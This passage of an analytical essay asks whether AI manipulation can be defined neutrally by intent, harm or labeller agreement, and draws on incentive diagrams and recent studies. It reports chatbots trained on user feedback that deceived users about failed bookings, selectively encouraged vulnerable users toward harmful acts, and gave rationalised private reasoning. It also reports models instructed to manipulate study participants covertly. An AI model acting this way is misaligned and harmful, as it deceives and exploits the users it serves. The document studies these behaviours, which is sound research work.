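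The condition can't separate manipulation from other influence that works. A maths tutor trained on test results also meets it, since the tutor gives certain hints because they help students learn. The condition only covers whether the system exerts an influence by accident, so we still have to say which kinds of influence are manipulative. In its March 2026 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the looser sense alongside Klenk's account and several other answers, and leaves the choice between them open.

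### Reading incentives from a diagram

Engineers who have tried to make some of these ideas precise often start with incentives, because a system that earns more reward by influencing people is likely to learn to do so. Carroll and colleagues explain how to use a causal influence diagram to look for incentives. The diagram has one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for relevant facts about the world, including its users, and a third for the reward the system is trained to maximise. Arrows show which nodes affect which.

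Take a system that recommends posts. The user's present state, meaning her tastes and mood, affects which post the system picks today. Her state and the post together determine today's reward, which might be a click. But the post also affects her state tomorrow, and her state tomorrow affects tomorrow's reward. One can therefore trace a path

post today → user's state tomorrow → reward tomorrow

If the system is trained to maximise total reward over many days, it has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive over the user's state, because changing her can raise that total. The incentive disappears if the system is trained only on today's click, since later rewards don't count. Developers can use the diagram to find ways to remove or weaken the incentive, such as shortening the period over which reward counts or training the system with a deliberately false model in which its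 posts don't affect the user.

For the companion app, the path runs from a message to the user's guilt, then to a longer conversation, then to reward. But an interesting reply also lengthens the conversation, so a similar path runs through the user's interest. Whoever draws the diagram can give guilt and interest separate nodes or combine them in a single node called "user's state". With a single node, the diagram doesn't distinguish an app that keeps users talking by interesting them from one that does so by making them feel guilty. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear which nodes are correct.

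With separate nodes, someone still has to decide which incentive is objectionable. Some researchers let developers specify a "delicate state", the parts of a person, such as beliefs or moods, that the developers don't want the system to have an incentive to change. A developer could include guilt and leave out interest. That seems right for the companion app, but it is a decision about how a chatbot may influence people, and it can't be derived from the diagram.

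Finding an incentive also doesn't show that a system acts on it. The system may have had too little training to learn that making people feel guilty works, or it may have learned a different strategy.

### From incentive to intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to different ways the world might work and by how much it values each outcome. Under their definition, the agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better.

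Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been fixed whatever it did. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance and is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't have planted the bomb if it couldn't affect what happened to Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it couldn't affect Sibella, so he intends Rufus's death but not hers.

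We can apply this to the companion app with invented numbers. Suppose a guilt-tripping message keeps a user for ten more minutes, a plain goodbye keeps her for none, and the app values only minutes. Let *a* be the guilt trip, *b* the plain goodbye and *O* the thing we are asking about. The app intends to affect *O* if the guilt trip is better as things stand but

value(*a*) ≤ value(*b*, with *O* as *a* would have made it)

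If *O* is how long she stays, we imagine a plain goodbye after which she stays for ten minutes anyway. Both sides are then 10, so the app intends to keep her. If *O* is her guilt, we imagine that she gets a plain goodbye but feels just as guilty, and so stays. Both sides are again 10, so the app intends to make her feel guilty. But if *O* is the sleep she loses, we imagine that she leaves at once and is tired tomorrow regardless. The right side is 0, so her lost sleep is only a side effect. (The full definition also covers agents with several aims at once, such as a Louis who wants both people dead.)

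This result is elegant because it separates the guilt, which the app uses, from the tiredness, which is a side effect. But it depends on the app having a model of the world that includes guilt. If the app has learned only that certain words precede longer conversations, it intends only the longer conversations.

Whether we find intent can also depend on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, we conclude that he intended to save George. To conclude that he also intended to spare his shoes, we have to compare it with saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the comparison to include what society regards as the "moral" choice. So even a definition built from probabilities and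 utilities can require a judgment about what the agent should have done.

Henry Ashton's account is closer to criminal law. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his basic definition, a system intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe whether the result occurs;
- it foresees that its action will cause the result;
- the result benefits it.

The companion app could have replied with a plain goodbye. It can detect whether the user keeps typing, and its training rewarded longer conversations. Foresight is harder to establish, because a model can produce a sentence that keeps the user talking without predicting that effect.

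Criminal law wouldn't excuse Louis for Sibella's death just because he didn't aim at it. Foreseeing a side effect as virtually certain without aiming at it is called oblique intent, and in Britain it can be enough for murder. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to include such side effects. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) suggests that algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as a side effect than to aim at them. Under the adapted definition, an app that foresaw its users' lost sleep could count as intending it, although it didn't in the first calculation. Choosing between the two definitions means deciding how much responsibility goes with foresight, which courts have long argued about.

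Another approach is to test whether a system's behaviour depends on its effects. Kenton and other researchers, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, defined agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. The mud doesn't fit this definition, because it would lie on the pavement whether or not it diverted anyone. To test the companion app, a developer could retrain it with simulated users who leave faster when it sulks. If the sulking stopped, this would be good evidence that the app had sulked because sulking kept users from leaving.

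These tests need different kinds of access, and outsiders can carry out hardly any of them on a commercial product.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it could show about the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagram | Details of the training, including the reward and the period it covers | Guilt-tripping users would have earned reward |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition | The system's own probabilities and values | It sends the messages in order to make users stay |
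| Ashton's four conditions | Details of the training, and evidence of what the system foresees | It expects guilt to keep them |
| Changing the effects | The ability to retrain the system or alter its surroundings | The messages last only as long as they work |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is the most demanding because it requires knowing a language model's probabilities and values, which nobody writes down. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues hoped that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, would eventually reveal them. Until it does, we can mostly say only that a system behaves as if it had certain aims.

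### A chatbot that learned whom to target

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence of what such behaviour looks like. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained it on these ratings, without telling it to manipulate anyone, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

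The experiments used four settings, with 128,000 opening situations in total. Users asked for help with personal problems, for a booking, for advice about trying something harmful, or for views on politics. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it.

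Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic. They gave most simulated users backgrounds that suggested independence, and these users rewarded good advice. The rest seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The trained model also answered two requests differently when they differed only in how they described the user's character.

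The model gave harmful encouragement to the users who would reward it and withheld it from those who wouldn't, so it clearly behaved this way partly because of the influence it had. This selectivity is better evidence of something like intent than a high rate of bad answers would be, since a model that had merely picked up bad habits would probably show them to everyone. But the model may have learned to link certain descriptions with certain replies without ever representing anyone as easy to exploit.

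The researchers also let a model reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. It nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, though it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed good. It rarely stated a harmful motive. Taken at face value, this reasoning suggests misguided paternalism more than an intent to exploit users. But Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They suspect that training had distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned reward. So a developer can't establish or rule out intent just by reading a model's private reasoning.

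One attempt to fix the problem shows why it matters what we count as hidden. In the booking setting, the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but instead tried to put people off, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The chatbot asks this openly and says nothing false, so a test that looked only for false statements would not flag it. But the user can't see that the booking has already failed, or that this is why the chatbot brought up the weather.

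Standard tests did little better. The models often scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to change the behaviour.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers describe some of the feedback as unrealistic, but they argue that even a small minority of real users who reward bad behaviour could be enough to produce it. That inference is reasonable, though the experiments don't show how many such users there are. The therapy-like conversations are the closest to the companion app, and they raise the worry that the app might send its guilt trips only to its loneliest users. A company that checked a random sample of goodbyes could then easily miss them.

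### What the company should have known

An investigator with enough access could learn a lot about the companion app without making any value judgement, so people with very different values should be able to agree on the findings. Training records would show whether long conversations earned reward and whether guilt trips became more common as a result. Retraining could show whether the app would still send these messages if they had no effect, and a survey could show what users know about them.

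They could also agree that the same facts hold for the maths tutor, which has an incentive to change what students believe, gives hints because they work, and doesn't explain how it chose them. To say that only the app has hidden something, we need a standard of disclosure under which its users ought to know why it sulks, but students have no similar claim to know why an exercise was chosen. Most people would probably accept that standard here, since few users would be happy to learn that the app sulks at them because doing so is profitable. It would be harder to agree on what the campaign chatbot should disclose about the facts it leaves out.

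If nobody can establish that the app itself has intent, the accusation falls on the company, and we need a standard of care to judge it by. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* notes that direct and oblique intent concern what was actually in someone's mind, while recklessness and negligence are partly objective. Negligence usually means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done. Before 2024, a company might reasonably have assumed that training on user feedback would at worst make its chatbot flatter people. After Williams and colleagues' experiments, it is harder to excuse a company that trains on such feedback and never checks how its app treats the most dependent users. People will still disagree about how many conversations it should check, but a company that has found the guilt trips in its logs and leaves them in place can no longer say that nobody intended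 them.

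## Whether harm to a person's interests can be judged neutrally

Even if we can't establish what the companion app intended, we can look at what happened to its users. A harm test appeals to engineers and regulators because it excludes harmless influence, such as a maths tutor's hints, and because harm seems measurable. People can count lost sleep, lost money and hospital admissions without a theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls harm perhaps the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, and the EU's ban already uses a threshold of significant harm.

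But to say that the app harmed a user, we have to judge how she would have been without it and whether that would have been better, and people can disagree about both.

### Better off than what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) expressed this comparison mathematically in *Counterfactual harm*. They started from a definition that many philosophers accept, under which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it.

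Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have lived without it. It therefore harms 10% of patients, while the first treatment harms nobody. For a single patient,

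harm = max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

*U* measures how well off the patient is, and the default is what we compare the treatment with, here no treatment. The "max" keeps one patient's benefit from cancelling out another's harm. This matters for chatbots too, because a company might truthfully report that its companion app makes the average user less lonely even though the app has made one user in ten much lonelier.

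Nobody can observe how a user would have done without the app, and a trial comparing two groups may not reveal it either. Richens and colleagues calculate it from a causal model, so the answer depends on how accurate the model is. A developer also has to decide how much harm to accept in return for a benefit. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting the harm a second time, multiplied by a number λ. If λ is 0, the two treatments are equally good, and if it is positive, the first is better. The formula doesn't determine how large λ should be.

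The default is harder to choose than the medical example suggests. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. He is worse off than if she had, but few people would say she harmed him, so Richens and colleagues take not giving the clubs as the default. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she owes them to him, so the default is to hand them over and she harms him by keeping them. In cases like this, we have to know what people owe each other before we can calculate harm.

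Richens and colleagues accept that no default suits every situation and leave the choice to whoever uses the formula. They consider this a strength, since medical researchers also have to decide what to compare a drug with. That is a good defence of the formula, but people who disagree about what a company owes its users can still choose different defaults and calculate different amounts of harm from the same data.

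The company behind the companion app would probably compare it with having no app, and a lonely user may well be better off with it. A critic would compare it with the same app without the guilt trips, which is a better way to judge the guilt trips because it isolates their effect. A comparison for a whole product is harder to find, because people who lose one app will do something else with their time.

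The company might add that its users would otherwise have lost the same sleep to a rival's app. Philosophers discuss this problem using cases like one in which Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have. Alice seems to have harmed Bob, even though he would have lost the clubs anyway. Richens and colleagues reach this result by imagining that Alice leaves Bob alone and Eve still doesn't rob him.

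Richens and colleagues don't always make that assumption. In one case, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob because that is the only way to keep Eve from torturing him to death. Alice seems to harm Bob only in the first case. They therefore ignore her effect on Eve in the first case and include it in the second, where it was her reason for shooting. The same equations describe both cases, so this difference in treatment can't come from the equations.

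*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm so that an action does no harm, in the strict sense, compared with an alternative that would have turned out even worse. If an automated car drives into a fence and injures Bob, it hasn't harmed him compared with doing nothing if that would have injured him more. But Bob's lawyer might want to compare the crash with braking earlier. Under the same rule, Alice doesn't harm Bob by stealing his dollar, compared with leaving him to Eve, if Eve would have left him worse off.

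### What counts as better off

Even with an agreed default, we need a way to measure how well off someone is. Richens and colleagues use the person's own preferences. That works for patients who want to survive. But influence can change what people want, as it did for the woman who in January ruled out three hours a day and in March approved of it.

One could instead define harm with a list of bad things that can happen to people. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman's list, which Richens and colleagues discuss, includes pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. They object that someone who steals half of a lottery prize harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich and has none of these problems. The list also doesn't settle whether the stop-smoking chatbot does harm on balance. It includes mental discomfort, so the chatbot harms every smoker it frightens. But it also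 includes lung disease, which quitting makes less likely, so we have to weigh weeks of dread against a chance of living longer.

Whether the companion app harms its user similarly depends on what is good for her. If pleasure is what matters, she may be better off, because she enjoys the conversations. She may also be better off if what matters is getting what she wants. But if friendship with other people is good for her whether or not she misses it, she may have lost something important. A survey of users' happiness will settle the question only for people who already think that happiness is what counts.

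### Baselines for a news feed

In 2022, two groups of researchers tried to protect users of recommender systems without first deciding which preferences are good for people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worried that a recommender can gain by changing users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. They chose some changes they considered fairly safe and flagged any recommender that moved users far from these.

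The researchers' simplest baseline was the user's initial tastes, which they called "very crude". A system trained to respect only this baseline would keep people's tastes from changing, so they added a second baseline for how tastes would change naturally. Ideally, this meant how users' tastes would develop if they could see everything available and had full control over the process. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers substituted a recommender that picks items at random.

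They tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 for how well its choices suited the tastes users ended up with, but −0.08 for how well they suited the tastes users started with. When the researchers also rewarded it for suiting the tastes in both baselines, the first score fell to 5.28 and the second rose to 6.21. So developers can train a system to take a baseline into account with some loss of engagement, at least if real people change in roughly the way the simulated users did.

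This doesn't show that a random feed is the right baseline. In the simulation, the random feed also changed people's tastes, but in a different direction from the other recommenders. On a real platform, its effect would depend on what people post. If supporters of one party write two-thirds of the political posts, a random feed will mostly show users that party's views.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove an AI system's incentive to change any part of a user's state that the developer has marked as delicate, such as political beliefs. Training calculates the system's reward as if the delicate state had followed its default course, so changing that state doesn't increase the reward.

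They illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. The agent earns 1 by going the long way, or 10 by pushing the person into a river and taking the short path. If training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, pushing them earns nothing, and the agent goes the long way.

This method removes a system's incentive to use people as a means, but it still needs a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting it by simulating a recommender that the developer trusts, assuming a rule for how people change, or holding people's beliefs fixed. Removing the incentive doesn't remove the influence. In their simulation, users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Farquhar and colleagues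 point out that the method keeps people safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to be bad, which is hard to prove.

They also had to decide what to protect. They marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, because earning loyalty through good service seemed fine. A critic of companion apps might want to protect loyalty first.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked what we should say about both methods if users would have moved left or right, or become more polarised, without the system.

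How far a recommender has moved a user depends on the baseline. Suppose a political scale runs from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and a regulator allows a system to move people by up to 0.2. A user starts at 0 and reaches 0.4 after a year with a recommender. With no feed, she would have reached 0.3, because most of her colleagues are conservative. With a chronological feed, she would have reached −0.1, because the people she follows who post most often are on the left. The recommender moved her by 0.1 compared with no feed, which is within the limit, but by 0.5 compared with a chronological feed, which exceeds it.

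| Baseline | Her position under it | Distance from 0.4 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting point | 0 | 0.4 | No |
| No feed | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Chronological feed | −0.1 | 0.5 | No |

People can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the system went too far. The company will prefer to compare its recommender with no feed, and can argue that this shows what its product added to her life. A critic can reply that the company had to show posts to her in some order and could have used chronological order.

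None of the baselines is an obvious neutral point. The chronological feed would exceed the limit if we compared it with no feed, since the two positions are 0.4 apart. Having no feed would exceed the limit if we compared it with her starting point, even though no system would have influenced her. The result is the same for every baseline only if the limit is below 0.1, where the recommender always fails, or 0.5 or more, where it always passes.

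A regulator could require companies to report all three distances, which would at least stop them from reporting only the most flattering one. But the distances measure influence, not harm. If she moved to the right because she read accurate reports about her city's finances, she may be better informed than she would have been under any of the baselines. Someone who thinks her new views are mistaken will probably see the same change as a loss.

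### Manipulation that helps

Even if everyone agreed on a baseline and a measure of how well off people are, a test based on harm would still miss manipulation that benefits the person being manipulated.

Carroll and colleagues give organ donation as an example of manipulation that benefits its target. Far more people are registered as donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in, partly because changing a default takes effort. The example is odd because most of the benefit goes to the people who receive the organs. The donor benefits only if she wanted to help strangers after her death.

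The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away, perhaps with a guilt trip. She is better off by almost any measure, and the friend has helped her keep to her own decision. Still, it seems that it would have been better to help her without manipulating her. If harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, there would be nothing to regret here. The encyclopedia notes that few philosophers, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it causes harm.

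One reply is that the process of manipulation is itself a harm. Carroll and colleagues mention the argument that even beneficial manipulation often harms people because it overrides their autonomy or rational deliberation, and El-Sayed and colleagues' idea of process harm is similar. This explains why the friend's guilt trip is regrettable, but it makes harm much less useful as a test. Engineers wanted to use harm to exclude harmless influence. If manipulating someone always harms them, engineers have to identify manipulation some other way before they can find the harm.

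### Does manipulation damage autonomy?

Some claims about process harm are factual. Researchers could check whether people who have often been guilt-tripped trust their own judgement less or find later decisions harder. If they do, manipulation has damaged their ability to run their own lives, and most people would count that as a harm. But people who object to the process usually mean that it is bad even when it has no such effects.

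The philosopher Sarah Buss questioned this in her 2005 paper *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons*. Her argument has two parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, manipulation doesn't take away people's ability to choose, and usually relies on it. The woman's friend gave her a reason to feel guilty, but she still decided for herself whether to go back. Second, an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily reject all manipulation. Buss calls manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which people often encourage, and may need to encourage, through behavior we could fairly call manipulative.

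Buss thinks we sometimes have a duty not to manipulate each other, but that this duty has little to do with the value of autonomy. An essay on informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance supports part of her case. It argues that a patient can decide autonomously even if she is ignorant or mistaken about her treatment, although she may not know enough to give valid consent.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that autonomy involves more than making a choice. Someone who knows what she wants and reasons well may still fail to get it because her beliefs are false, and according to the encyclopedia, it is plausible to call this a loss of some form of autonomy. A driver who follows false directions to the wrong town has made every decision himself but hasn't gone where he wanted to go. Defenders can also say that the manipulation involved in courtship isn't the wrongful kind.

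Both sides can agree about what happened to the driver, but they disagree about whether autonomy means only making your own choices or also being able to achieve your aims. No experiment could settle that. So the claim that manipulation harms people by damaging their autonomy is partly a claim about which kind of autonomy is worth protecting. Buss's argument shows that engineers can't treat this claim as a simple observation, though the claim could still be true.

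In the abusive partner case, a defender of autonomy could say that the guilt trip reduced the woman's autonomy for an evening but protected it for years. Someone who thinks we shouldn't override a person's autonomy even to increase it later will reject that tradeoff.

Massimo Renzo avoids the trade-off by describing a wrong that doesn't depend on harm. In his view, someone who manipulates you for your own good aims at your happiness but doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your own ends. The friend may therefore have wronged the woman without making her worse off. This seems a better description of what is regrettable about the guilt trip, but it bases the objection on respect instead of harm, and respect is no easier to measure.

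### Harms that nearly everyone recognises

Some harms don't depend much on these choices. If a chatbot talks a healthy man into suicide, or persuades a pensioner to send her savings to a fraudster, nearly everyone will agree that it has harmed them. They are worse off than they were before, and than they would have been with no chatbot or a better one, whether we measure pleasure, satisfied wishes or a list of things that are good for people. Serious injury, severe illness and lasting dependence that someone desperately wants to escape are also harms of this kind.

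People disagree even about whether death is always a harm to someone who is terminally ill and in pain, and some climbers knowingly accept a high risk of dying. But a regulator could reasonably use a list of widely recognized harms without expecting much opposition. Such a list was enough for some of Williams and colleagues' 2024 chatbot experiments, because few people would defend a chatbot that encourages someone to take dangerous drugs.

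Like the EU's threshold, the list covers little of what people worry about in the five invented cases. It would apply to the exercise coach and the companion app only in extreme circumstances, and not at all to the shopping assistant.

A test based on harm to a person's interests also has trouble with the campaign chatbot. Suppose the chatbot changes the votes of 1% of its million users, in an election that the other candidate would have won by 5,000 votes. It has changed the result, but hardly any of those 10,000 voters could point to a loss they have suffered. To call this a harm, we have to say that a society can be worse off because of how its members made up their minds, which again requires a view about how they ought to do so.

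Serious harm also doesn't show that anyone manipulated the victim. A financial adviser can give honest advice that loses a client's savings. A regulator who wants to ban manipulation, and not just dangerous products, therefore needs a criterion besides harm.

The disagreement returns when harms are small. If the companion app's guilt trips keep a user talking for ten extra minutes every night, that adds up to about 60 hours a year. That sounds like a serious loss if she would otherwise have been asleep or with friends, but much less so if she would have been scrolling through another app.

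## Whether people agree on what counts as manipulation

People could disagree about whether those 60 hours matter, but that doesn't show that many do. If nearly everyone called the same messages manipulative, a developer could use the word without settling the philosophical disputes behind it. The definition's verdicts would then be neutral. Researchers can test for this by asking people to label messages and comparing the labels.

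### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine Google DeepMind experiments covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had hidden instructions to push them in one direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in about half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their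 payment.

After consulting outside experts, the researchers took eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making people doubt those around them, and making people doubt their own perception. Another language model searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal. Both rates were more than twice as high in simulated conversations. In those conversations, a model that was simply helping the user decide used cues in 1.9% of responses, so a one-sided goal seems to be enough to produce some of these tactics.

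The tactics did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In finance, they may have helped. Among people who were undecided or already leaned the way the model was pushing, 49% moved much further that way when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 42% when it had only a goal and 17% of those who read the cards. In public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards but did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while maligning an out-group was associated with more. So a developer can't infer how manipulative a chatbot is from how many minds it changes.

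Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to act on their opinions about policy and health, although those opinions strengthened less. These comparisons measured how participants were swayed, not whether they would have called the messages manipulative. Participants also discussed different topics, such as farm subsidies in India and public broadcasting in the US.

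Participants who discussed policy with the chatbot rated how balanced and objective it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.50 when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate and 3.70 when it had only a goal, though it argued for one side in both cases. The rating didn't measure whether participants thought they had been manipulated, but it suggests that they noticed little difference between two versions that the judge found very different.

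### What the labelling checks measured

Akbulut and colleagues first tested the judge on clear examples labelled by outside experts, and its labels matched theirs 94.8% of the time. They then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out obviously innocent responses and included many borderline ones. Two people labelled each response, and the judge's accuracy against their labels fell to 57.3%. When the judge flagged a cue in this set, the people confirmed it about 70% of the time. The 30.3% figure therefore depends partly on who does the labelling. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy, because the same judge labelled both sets of conversations.

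Finally, experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases. The researchers compared these labels with the judge's and with those of laypeople, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of inter-rater agreement. The formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people label 100 messages and each calls half of them manipulative. If they labelled at random, they would disagree on about 50 messages. If they disagree on only 20, alpha is about 0.6. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict.

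Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. Both values are very low, but choosing hard cases lowers alpha in two ways. First, people disagree more often about borderline messages. Second, if a set has no obviously innocent messages, people may call few of them innocent, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Suppose two people each call 90 out of 100 messages manipulative. By chance they would disagree about only 18, so if they actually disagree about 16, alpha is about 0.1, even though they gave the same answer 84 times.

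Akbulut and colleagues infer that the judge has a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues than laypeople do, but 0.15 on a small sample is weak support for that. The result also doesn't show that experts and the public never agree about manipulation, because the researchers had removed the cases where agreement was most likely. Neither the clear examples nor the hard ones can show how far people agree about messages picked at random, which is what a developer would most like to know.

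Some of the disagreement may come from the definitions. Appealing to fear, for example, means causing "excessive" negative emotions by exaggerating a danger or making one up. If the chatbot warns that facial recognition will scare people away from protests, a labeller who distrusts the police may not consider the warning exaggerated.

### Film scenes, a reality show and courtrooms

Other researchers have asked people to label whole conversations. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had 17 college students label dialogues from film scripts, with three students per dialogue. It defines mental manipulation as using language to change or control someone's state of mind for one's own benefit. Taken literally, this covers a job applicant who makes a good impression, so the students must have relied partly on their own sense of the word.

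All three students gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues in the final set, so any two of them agreed about 82% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.596. Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement and note that some students set a higher threshold for manipulation than others. Thresholds differed even more between people and machines. The language model GPT-4 picked out 1,378 dialogues as manipulative, but the researchers accepted only 464 of them.

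Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, found less agreement. Five students labelled 220 conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants scheme against one another, and their kappa was 0.429. They found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. They would often have needed to know what had really happened to label these, because an accusation may be fair and a denial may be true.

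Agreement was higher for the courtroom conversations in Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025), *CLAIM*. On a sample of 100, kappa was 0.68 for whether a conversation was manipulative and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was, but alpha was only 0.41 for which techniques that person used. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and tried to keep only those on which most of them agreed. This is a sensible way to build training data for a detector, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often people disagree.

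Labellers can also largely agree on which chatbots are manipulative while disagreeing on how manipulative a given conversation is. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations with chatbots from 1 to 5 for manipulation. They gave the same score only 35.3% of the time, but alpha was 0.61 because this version of the measure treats close scores as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. The ratings also separated chatbots with manipulative instructions from the others almost perfectly.

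People may find it easier to agree on how someone persuades than on whether they manipulate. For example, two people may agree more readily that a fundraiser told a sad story than that she told it manipulatively. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) mentions an earlier project in which people labelled the strategies used in conversations about giving to charity, and their agreement had an alpha above 0.70. The comparison is rough because the conversations and the labels were different.

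In all of these datasets, people agreed far more often than chance would predict, so they aren't using the word "manipulation" arbitrarily. But when two of Wang and colleagues' students judged the same dialogue, they disagreed nearly one time in five.

### Strategies from earlier papers

Anyone who builds a benchmark to score models on manipulation has to decide what counts as manipulation. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios, with another language model playing the user. The strategies come from earlier papers on subjects such as gaslighting, flattery by chatbots and an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, rather than from research on what people call manipulation. Some of the definitions clearly depend on a standard, such as those that refer to "excessive empathy" and "groundless panic".

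An automated judge gave each strategy a score from 0 to 10, so a conversation could score up to 150. Its instructions were not to "give 0 lightly" and to count even weak signs. It could also read the private reasoning a model wrote before each reply, which would help it detect hidden aims but gave it information no user would have.

This approach may count some attempts to avoid influencing people as manipulation. When the researchers told the DeepSeek-V3.2 model to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its benchmark scores for emotional blackmail and for making users dependent fell, but its scores for some other strategies, including obfuscation and posing as neutral, rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the increases may reflect cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation.

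Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one. The judge's totals mostly lay between 20 and 40, while some people's ranged from 0 to 120. Yue and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's scores to have the same average and spread, after which the correlation between human and automated scores was 0.459. They describe this as strong evidence of consistency, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21). Rescaling also removes differences in how strict people are, which a developer can't ignore because strictness determines whether a message counts as manipulative.

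One could avoid labels by measuring only how far a conversation changes someone's opinion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) take roughly this approach in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But they are especially worried about changes that come from "unfair cognitive influence", and someone has to decide which influence is unfair.

### The same nudge for the other side

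None of this shows whether people disagree because of their values. The clearest evidence that values matter comes from research on nudges. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, asked American adults and practising policymakers how ethical they found methods such as setting a default. People judged the same method more ethical when the researchers illustrated it with a policy that suited their politics, and less ethical when the policy went against their politics. Their judgements also depended on whether they supported the policymaker behind the nudge, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Don't nudge my politics*. When the researchers removed these political cues, liberals and conservatives gave similar answers.

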